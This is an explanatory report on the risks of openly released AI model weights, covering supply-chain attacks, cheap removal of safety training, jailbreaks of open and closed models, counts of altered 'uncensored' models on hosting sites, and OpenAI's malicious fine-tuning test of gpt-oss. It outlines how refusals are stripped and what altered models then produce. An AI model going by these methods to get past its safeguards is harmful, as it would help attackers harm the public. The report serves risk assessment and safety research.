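# Risks after an AI model is released openly: misuse of downloadable weights and attacks on the software around them

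## What an open-weight release contains, and what software runs it

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and change. Most of the download is a long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel explain in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the weights define how a model behaves and capture what it has learned, so anyone with a copy has the essential part of the model. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer or a partner runs. Users send it requests through an app or an API (an interface for other programs) without receiving the weights.

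*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) starts its timeline of key open-weight language models with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Most entries since 2025 come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, though the timeline also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss, from August 2025.

### What counts as open

People often call these models "open-source", which usually overstates what the developer has shared. Open-source software comes with the code anyone needs to rebuild the program. Weights are the product of training, and no one can repeat that training from the weights alone. Lambert therefore uses "open source" only for models whose developers also publish the training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2. Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much of their data but not all, fall in between.

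Other definitions use different criteria. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, requires a recipe for the training data as well as the weights and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with that definition and found none that supplies the recipe. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, considers only the licence, and counts a model as "fully open" if it has a licence the Initiative has approved, such as MIT or Apache. A model whose weights are published under the MIT licence but whose training data is kept secret therefore meets RedMonk's definition but not the Initiative's. The Linux Foundation's framework sorts models by the components that the developer releases.

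The weights matter most for risk because a person needs them to repurpose a model. Licence terms can forbid harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce these terms, citing allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

### From the developer to the user's machine

Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro into its own apps and API in late October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that until then nobody outside Moonshot could check the model's test results. The model was in practice closed during that time, and Moonshot could still change anything about it. Before releasing weights, a developer chooses the training data, carries out safety training (which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests) and decides whether to release the weights at all. Moonshot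 also cut hacking data at this stage, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

The developer then publishes a folder of files. The largest files contain the weights. Smaller ones describe the model's internal layout, list the fragments it splits text into, and provide a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The folder usually also includes a licence and a page of documentation.

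These files can be enormous. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Volunteers therefore compress popular models by rounding every weight to a less precise number. At half a byte per weight, a model with 30 billion weights shrinks from 60 gigabytes to about 15, small enough for a good graphics card, but loses some accuracy. The volunteer often packs the result into a single file in the GGUF format. Someone else may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. This changes the weights and takes far less computing than the original training. Anyone who compresses or fine-tunes a model can alter any part of what they pass on, including the settings and the chat template. Rounding also changes the whole file, so a downloader cannot verify a compressed copy by comparing its digital fingerprint with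 the one for the developer's original.

The volunteer uploads the copy to a hosting site, a public site from which people download models and datasets. The main one is Hugging Face, where Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. An account owner can replace a file after publishing it, and a program set to fetch the newest version will download the replacement. The site's staff can scan files, restrict access to them or delete them. Deletion stops new downloads from that page but doesn't remove copies made earlier.

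To run the model, the user needs a model server, a program such as vLLM, Ollama or llama.cpp that loads the weights into memory and answers requests. Whoever operates the server decides which standing instructions and filters apply, and can read every conversation. The largest models are more likely to run on a company's bank of specialised chips than on a laptop, but smaller models catch up quickly. The *Open-weight models* page from the research group Epoch AI includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best models from a year or less earlier.

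The last part is the application that people see, such as a chat window or a coding assistant. Its programmers build much of it from packages, which are reusable pieces of software that they install from a public index such as PyPI, the main index for Python. Installing one package commonly brings in dozens of others, and their code usually runs with the same access to files and passwords as the application. A package's maintainer, or anyone who steals the maintainer's login, can publish a new version at any time. All these files, packages and services from other people make up the application's software supply chain. An application that calls a closed model also has a supply chain, but it doesn't include downloaded weights.

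### Which controls survive a release

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and handles every user request, and most of the usual safeguards depend on this arrangement.

| Control | In a closed service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of abuse | The developer sees only the traffic on its own service |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer applies them to every exchange | They work only where the server's operator keeps them |
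| Account bans | The user loses the model | The user loses an account and keeps the copy |
| Repair of a flaw | Every user gets it at once | Only those who download the new version get it |
| Withdrawal | Use ends | Downloaded copies go on working |
| Safety training | Users cannot reach the weights to undo it | It comes with the weights, and fine-tuning can remove it |
| Leaving dangerous data out of training | It limits what the model knows | It still does, until someone trains the material back in |

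Only the items in the last two rows come with the file. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers the first of these, refusal training, weak. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. AISI's testers did not need to reverse it in DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, but it complied after they asked again a few times.

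Many people use open-weight models through companies that run them as a service. These companies can monitor use, filter content and ban customers, as the developer of a closed model can. But a customer who wants to avoid these controls can switch to a less strict provider or run the model on a private machine.

A developer also cannot undo an open release, whereas it can open a closed model at any time. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and Z.ai, which itself publishes open weights. The developer therefore has to judge the risk before release, both for the model as it is and for whatever others may later make of it.

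### The downloader as attacker and as victim

An open-weight release creates two kinds of risk. The first is misuse, in which someone downloads the model and uses it to harm other people, for instance by writing malware or making sexual images of someone without consent. The second is a supply-chain attack, in which someone harms downloaders by tampering with a model file or package they trust.

This difference determines which defences can work. Potential victims want protection and will, with some prompting, install a repaired version or scan a file before opening it. Attackers have no reason to do either, so measures that need the downloader's cooperation are nearly useless against misuse. Misuse becomes more serious as models grow more capable, and the relevant measure is marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. A tampered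 file, however, can do harm even if the model in it is weak, as long as people want to download it.

Some harm fits neither role. Özcan and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless data, and may not notice. A flaw in a popular model also passes into the products that other companies build on it.

### What openness is good for

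The most obvious benefit is control over one's own data, since a hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own premises and send nothing to an outside company. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas the provider of a closed model can change or retire it. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, using a model small enough to run on their phones.

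Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use than closed ones, for attackers as well as legitimate users. Mozilla's chief technology officer told reporters that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for up to 50 times less, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). AISI's measurements come close to that figure in one case. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a factor of about 45. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about two and a half times cheaper than the closed model AISI compared it with.

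Researchers need a model's weights to study the computations inside it, and open release gives them access they could hardly get otherwise. AISI's transparency team does part of its work on open-weight models. Outsiders can also test a developer's claims without asking permission. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities or respond to a break-in, without depending on a few closed providers. They also expect open release to spread power over AI beyond a few companies and countries.

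It is harder to say how large these benefits are. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and had to infer it from research on open-source software. There is better evidence on how widely developers use the models. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points, and developers most often named the cost of computing as the obstacle. Some benefits also require more than the weights. Nobody can reproduce a model's training without the data and code, and a customer who rents an open-weight model from a cloud company loses much of the privacy benefit.

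### How far open models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights were released. The paper excludes models that laboratories keep private, so the gap to the strongest models is probably larger.

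The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026). The best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with 160 points. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the closed models on either side of it were GPT-5.4 from March, with 157, and GPT-5.5 from April, with 162. They caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

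The difference between three months and six or seven is partly due to timing, because Epoch AI published its comparison before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model behind Raschka's figure. Timing and method cannot explain all of it, because Epoch's general index also gave a shorter lag, an average of four months, in May 2026.

The rest seems to depend on the subject tested. A general index averages many skills, and open-weight models trail further in some than in others. Kimi K3 ranked third on a general index in July, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models. That same month, the British and American governments' testing institutes published a joint study of its cyber capabilities, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability,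 study shows* that the model scored 32.2% in the study, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Closed models had also just improved sharply in this field. AISI counts the advances of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April among the largest it has seen in cyber capability. An open-weight model that has not matched such an advance remains level with earlier closed models in this field, however well it does in others.

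The lag is not always longer in cybersecurity, though. The American institute judged GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from December 2025 overall, but with one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. The lag also varies with the test. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model was still not far from the frontier. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, about five months after that model's release.

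AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. In that time, defenders with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a similarly capable model and run it without the developer's safeguards.

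## Safety training removed from released models

Safety training is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model after an open release. Removing it takes little time or money, and once one person has removed it, anyone else can download the modified model.

### Why safety training is easy to undo

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in a long first stage of training, from a vast amount of text on chemistry, programming and nearly every other subject. Safety training comes later and is brief by comparison. The developer gives the model examples of harmful requests and adjusts the weights until it refuses similar ones. These adjustments are small and mainly affect how the model responds, so a model that refuses to explain how a poison works usually retains what it learned about poisons.

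Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on examples of compliance, which makes it more likely to answer, and nothing in the file protects the refusals from being overwritten. Refusals are also fragile because they depend on a small part of the model. Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered this in 2024, and models became much more willing to answer once the researchers removed that part, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that…*.

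*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews earlier research on what it takes to remove safety training. One team removed it from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. Another team needed only about a hundred examples.

### What altered models will answer

In May 2026, Financial Times journalists used free software to remove the safeguards from a newer model, Meta's Llama 3.3, in less than ten minutes and without specialist hardware. Their article, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), reports that the altered model answered a question about the lethal dose of a poison, which the original had refused to discuss. In tests the newspaper ran with Alice, an AI safety company, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about a chemical attack on a crowd, wrote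 code for stealing credit card details, and wrote stories describing child sexual abuse.

Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses what its models can do and withholds any version it considers a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. Neither company argued that a model's refusals would remain in place after release.

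The newspaper gave examples but no rates. Alice had measured rates two months earlier in *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026), which tested five safety-trained models from five developers, each with between 8 and 30 billion weights. Orr gave each model 110 harmful requests, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, before and after removing its safeguards. Compliance rose from 5.8% to 98.0%. An AI model graded the answers and people checked the grades. Partial answers counted as refusals, and a request for malware counted as a success only if the answer contained functional code.

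Stronger safety training gave no more protection in this small sample. Nvidia's model refused all 110 requests before it was altered and complied with all 110 afterwards. Many altered models still put a warning before the harmful content, so the ability to recognise a dangerous request seems separate from the tendency to refuse it.

In a larger study, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion weights and checked whether the models stayed capable. For each model and kind of tampering, they ran an automated search for the most harmful result. They accepted a result only if the altered model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how far the model complied with harmful requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

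All 21 models exceeded 0.74 on this harm score under at least one kind of tampering. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Some already scored high before tampering, including one of Mistral's models at 0.64. The 21 also included "base" models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions well, so part of their increase may come from better answers rather than fewer refusals. The extra protection against tampering in five variants mostly failed, although some developers still hope to build safeguards that last.

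Hossain and colleagues also ran a few tests on larger models. One with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93, so size gave no protection in that range. The largest open-weight models are many times bigger and take far more computing power to change, but people have altered some of them. Stokel-Walker found altered versions of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face in November 2026, including one whose creator reports that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

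### The counter-terrorism benchmark

In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, published pilot results from its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, a test built around requests terrorists might make. The testers put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Two of the open-weight models were altered copies that other people had already published, and the testers compared them with the standard versions.

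The testers asked each question once, without following up or trying to talk a model out of a refusal. Some requests stated an intent to cause harm, some gave no reason, and some were presented as coming from a researcher. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press release for the pilot, adds that all the questions were in English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list.

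The graders recorded whether the model refused and judged whether its answer gave "uplift", meaning useful help beyond what a person could easily find with a web search. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals and about a third gave usable uplift. Another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the content.

The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across the whole group, compliance was 17% when the request stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the same request mentioned research. An attacker with an altered copy therefore gets more answers and doesn't need a cover story. However, the 89% and 100% figures come from only about 90 questions per model, and two copies cannot represent the thousands in circulation.

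How much an attacker gains by removing the safeguards also depends on the subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. Removing the safeguards therefore gives an attacker much more help with explosives, but adds less on the other subjects because an ordinary model would often have answered already.

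Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 from Abu Dhabi ranked safest. The two altered copies ranked lowest, along with two unaltered models from Mistral. A developer can evidently train an open-weight model to refuse about as well as a closed one. But Falcon3's rank applies only to the version its developer released, and anyone who downloads that version can alter it.

### Whether a willing answer is a useful one

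A compliance rate does not show whether an attacker could use the answers. Orr acknowledges this in the Alice study, where the graders did not check whether harmful content was correct. The study also cut off every answer after a few hundred words, which is enough for a simple phishing page but hardly enough for full instructions for producing a weapon.

Removing refusals can also damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost ability and searched only for the highest harm score, one model with 8 billion weights fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. Such a model would look dangerous in a test of compliance but be of little use to an attacker. The damage is avoidable, though, since the models behind the study's main results kept at least nine tenths of their score. An attacker can make several versions and keep the most capable one.

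Tech Against Terrorism's measure of uplift, whether a response helps more than a web search would, is a better guide to risk than refusal rates. Models gave something short of a full refusal to 43% of requests, but only about a third of all responses provided uplift. If full refusals gave no help, roughly a quarter of the other responses were no more useful than a web search. The press release gives no uplift figure for the two altered models, so their rates of 89% and 100% probably overstate how often they would help a terrorist.

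The objection is strongest for small models, which make up much of the supply. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models on Hugging Face, found that 41% had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good laptop. The objection weakens as models improve, because an altered model can use whatever abilities the original had. Stokel-Walker cites tests in which Anthropic's researchers got GLM-5.3 to write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its restrictions.

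### Closed models also fail to refuse

Users can also get around the safety refusals of closed models. The German broadcaster DW reports that several media organisations got chatbots to help with bioweapons or bomb attacks by wording their questions carefully. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a study in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning service. If refusals are unreliable in closed models too, removing them from an open-weight model adds less risk than the compliance rates suggest.

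But closed models differ widely in how well they resist. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques and without changing its weights. The same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards in place. The researchers chose the attacks, and they work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Still, their result is consistent with the benchmark, in which Claude was among the safest models even though the testers found reworded requests effective in general.

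When the developer of a closed model blocks a jailbreak, a user who depends on it has to find another, perhaps in the middle of a long task. Someone running a copy of an open model with its safety training removed never faces this interruption.

### How one altered copy serves many users

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and says the danger comes from highly motivated attackers. But an unskilled user can download a copy whose safeguards someone else has removed, at the risk that this person has also planted malware in it.

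Between January 2024 and March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 models on Hugging Face with their safety training removed. They came from at least 1,055 accounts, most of which published just one. Other accounts then uploaded 8,164 compressed copies of these models, and three accounts made 52% of these copies. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or roughly nine per model.

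This division of labour makes altered models hard to withdraw. If a hosting site deletes the original, the compressed copies remain under other accounts and often on other sites. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that a third of the unrestricted models they had identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other platforms. Because the copying is heavily concentrated, hosting sites could slow the flow of new copies by acting against a few busy accounts. One of the three largest accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data.

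Removing a model's safeguards has become easier. It used to require some knowledge of the model's internals, but in late 2025 a new tool reduced the work to a single command. Monthly production of original altered models rose from about 89 to about 338.

That surge does not explain the growth in applications. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, people were already creating many more applications that used altered models by mid-2025, months before the tool appeared. 10a Labs links this growth to a registry that made such models easy to install. One family of altered models that is available there by default is used in 30% of the applications. Of the applications, 110 mention Telegram, where people who cannot install anything only have to send messages to a bot.

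Lin and colleagues examined three underground forums and found 32 listings related to unrestricted models. Some experienced members gave newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building cheap substitutes for the AI services that criminals sell.

Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that mass distribution is different. A published copy without safeguards therefore adds little risk of misuse by experts, but the risk it adds from other people depends on whether it can do more than the tools they already have.

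### What the counts and downloads show

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 altered models whose tags advertised the removal of safeguards. Other counts use different definitions.

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stokel-Walker | More than 6,500 | Models with any of several such tags, July 2026 |
| Orr | More than 4,800 | Models with one such tag, March 2026 |
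| 10a Labs | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | Pages found by keyword and sorted by an AI model, January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Lin and colleagues | 11,598 | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had any, 2025 |

All these numbers measure the supply of altered models. The count of 6,500 pages may overstate the number of distinct dangerous models, because uploaders choose their own tags and many entries are copies of the same model in different sizes. It also misses altered models that have no tag.

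Download counts can overstate how many people use these models. The maker of one tool for removing safety training told the Financial Times that people had created more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests for certain files. Its standard figures include repeat downloads by the same user, so a program that requests the same file every night adds a download each time, even if it only checks the file's details. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open models, notes that automated tests also inflate the totals, particularly for small models.

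Download figures can also understate use, because someone who downloads a model once and then offers it to thousands of customers adds only one download to the count. *The ATOM Report* finds that downloads agree well with other evidence of how popular models are, so they are useful for comparing popularity, but they don't measure what people ask the models.

The most striking download figure in the study by Lin and colleagues, over 19 million, is for an unaltered base model from Mistral. The model was published without safeguards and is widely used as a starting point for other work, so its popularity is poor evidence of criminal demand.

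10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended a model altered to remove its safety training. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious because they served purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve lawful or harmful ends. The largest group, at 37%, was general chatbots, and 16% were cybersecurity tools. Defenders may want these tools as much as attackers do, since security testing can require code that an ordinary model would refuse to write.

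Even an application designed for malicious use may not have harmed anyone. The applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars (bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each. Lin and colleagues found signs of demand elsewhere, including a service that reportedly had 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. But they count erotic role-play services as malicious, and some of that role-play is legal.

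Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI helped with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. It does not report how many of these cases involved models with their safety training removed. There is therefore much stronger evidence that such models are available than that they have caused harm, partly because developers have no record of how a model is used on a private machine.

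### Losing safeguards by accident

Some people remove safeguards unintentionally. A company might fine-tune a model on harmless data, such as customer-service records or medical texts. If none of the new examples calls for a refusal, nothing in the training preserves the model's tendency to refuse. The model gets better at the new task but may start to answer harmful requests that it used to decline.

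Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning, which made models more harmful with hardly any loss of ability. Its effect was much weaker than that of deliberate attacks. For one Llama model with 8 billion weights, the average harm score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. One protective method that did almost nothing against attackers lowered the score after harmless fine-tuning to 0.26, so a safeguard that fails against attackers may still help careless users.

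A company that fine-tunes a model can easily miss a loss of safety training, because its own tests will probably measure how well the model does the new job. It would have to repeat the tests for harmful requests after every round of fine-tuning, since the developer's published results apply only to the original weights.

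## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before release

OpenAI assumed that some users would undo the safety training of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to find out before the release how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually measured instead how often the published version refused harmful requests.

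### How the team played the attacker

OpenAI tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 120 billion weights. The team imagined an attacker who had machine-learning experts, specialised data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned the model as this attacker might, using OpenAI's best training methods, and called the procedure "malicious fine-tuning".

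OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, using reinforcement learning to reward compliance. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earns rewards more likely. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its score on a difficult science test.

For biology, OpenAI also trained the model to search the web, because the company had found that browsing raises scores in this field. The training material included public and in-house biology questions, along with laboratory protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for experiments. OpenAI's closed model o3 had inserted errors into these protocols for gpt-oss to find. The team added this exercise after early experiments showed that gpt-oss was furthest from expert level at spotting such mistakes.

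For cybersecurity, OpenAI used 264 exercises from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line with hacking tools and a web browser. The team blocked every site they could find that published solutions.

OpenAI judges dangerous capabilities by its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI wanted to know whether an altered gpt-oss would come near that level. It also compared the altered model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to see whether it would exceed the capabilities of models people could already download.

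### What the altered models could do

The biology training raised many scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. On long written questions about how to create a biological threat, the published version scored zero because it always refused, while the altered version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. But the altered version was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even after the extra training.

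The altered model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and scored lower on OpenAI's other three biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average.

The version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for harm was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology, though often by a small margin. In SecureBio's tests it was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. Its clearest lead came on a new test in which models had to explain why an experiment had gone wrong. The test used protocols that experts had written for it and that were not online. Even the unaltered gpt-oss beat the other open-weight models on this test. These comparisons probably overstate gpt-oss's lead, since the team did not fine-tune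 the other models for harm or give them the same tools.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The altered model's score on professional-level contests rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

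An attacker could also let the model try repeatedly. The team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live system would probably attract attention.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model had not reached the High capability level in either field. The card adds that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add to the biological help available, but only slightly.

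### The argument from marginal risk

OpenAI therefore based its case for release partly on marginal risk. It argued that gpt-oss added little to what existing models and tools already made possible, so releasing it would add little harm. This is reasonable for a developer deciding alone. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, attackers could still have downloaded the three rival models, while legitimate users would have gone without a useful one.

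Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had set out an academic version of the argument in February 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their framework has six steps. An analyst first names a specific threat, then establishes how serious it is without open-weight models and what defences already exist. After that, the analyst judges the evidence that open models add to the risk. Finally, the analyst considers how easily defenders could respond and states the assumptions behind the verdict. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

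Their method does not always favour release. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made without consent, and low for automated searches for software flaws. For the second judgment, they assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that the balance between them would not shift much as models improved. Open-weight models have since become far better at hacking, so those assumptions need checking again.

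OpenAI's test covers only part of what Kapoor and colleagues ask for. It measured capability, mostly through harmless tasks that resemble steps in an attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk. But a model can increase harm without being more capable than its rivals, for instance if it is cheaper to run or makes things up less often.

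Some harms also grow with the number of users, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* with the example of bad health advice. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at more than 3 million a month, though repeat downloads may inflate that number. OpenAI did not try to measure lesser crimes in its test, such as those that a later malware prototype using gpt-oss might make possible.

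### Whether the test found the worst case

The second premise, that gpt-oss adds little, depends on how close OpenAI came to getting as much out of the model as an attacker could. It probably came fairly close by the standards of August 2025. Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, and several further attempts to improve the model failed. Combining many answers by vote did not raise the biology scores, and none of the other methods OpenAI tried in cybersecurity added more than four percentage points.

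The team also lists ways its test may have fallen short. Its training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. It used simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by splitting an attack among several cooperating copies of a model. It also did not try to teach the model the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

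METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, and METR judged that the company had met five of its six most urgent requests and partly met the sixth. One recommendation led OpenAI to correct a biology test that had overstated the models' performance. The outside review was narrow, because OpenAI asked only for changes it could make within 14 business days and METR did not assess whether the company should release the weights.

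METR also had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR identified a gap in the test that matters particularly for open-weight models. The test did not cover the possibility that a company with more money than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up, might retrain gpt-oss extensively for honest purposes and publish the result. Attackers with small budgets could then download a more capable model without paying for training that the test assumed they could not afford.

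The weights also remain available while methods for modifying and using them improve. Casper and colleagues note that a small amount of fine-tuning, or more time to reason, can raise a model's performance well above what was advertised. They also list other ways to change a model that researchers have hardly studied from an attacker's point of view, including merging it with another model. OpenAI's result is best read as an estimate of what a strong team could do with gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, since nobody can calculate an upper limit on what later techniques could achieve.

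The margin below the High threshold was also thinner in biology than in cybersecurity. METR describes o3 as close to that threshold. o3 had beaten the experts' baselines on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using, and fell short only on finding errors in protocols. An altered gpt-oss that performs about as well as o3 on outside tests is therefore not far below the threshold, and much of the evidence that it is below comes from its weakness at troubleshooting experiments.

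### Which baseline counts

The problem with the first premise is that a developer can choose among several baselines, which lead to different conclusions about the same model.

| Baseline | Result for the altered gpt-oss in biology | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models of mid-2025 | Often slightly ahead, clearly ahead on one test | The baseline rises with every stronger release |
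| OpenAI's o3 without refusals | Behind on most internal tests, about equal on SecureBio's | Outsiders cannot download o3 |
| Human experts | Ahead on some tests, behind on finding errors in protocols | A test score is not the same as success in a laboratory |
| People without modern AI | Not measured | It requires trials with people, which are slower and more expensive |

In the comparison with o3, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get from the closed model by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. But the attacker would have to do this on OpenAI's own service, whereas gpt-oss can run on a private machine, so equal scores don't mean equal risk. However, Kapoor and colleagues also argue that analysts should test a closed model's safeguards before assuming they work.

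*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines that exclude modern AI, for example by allowing only 2023 technology, from those that include the riskiest models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found that they use the two kinds inconsistently. When the baseline includes existing models, each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

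The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. It also acknowledges that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep".

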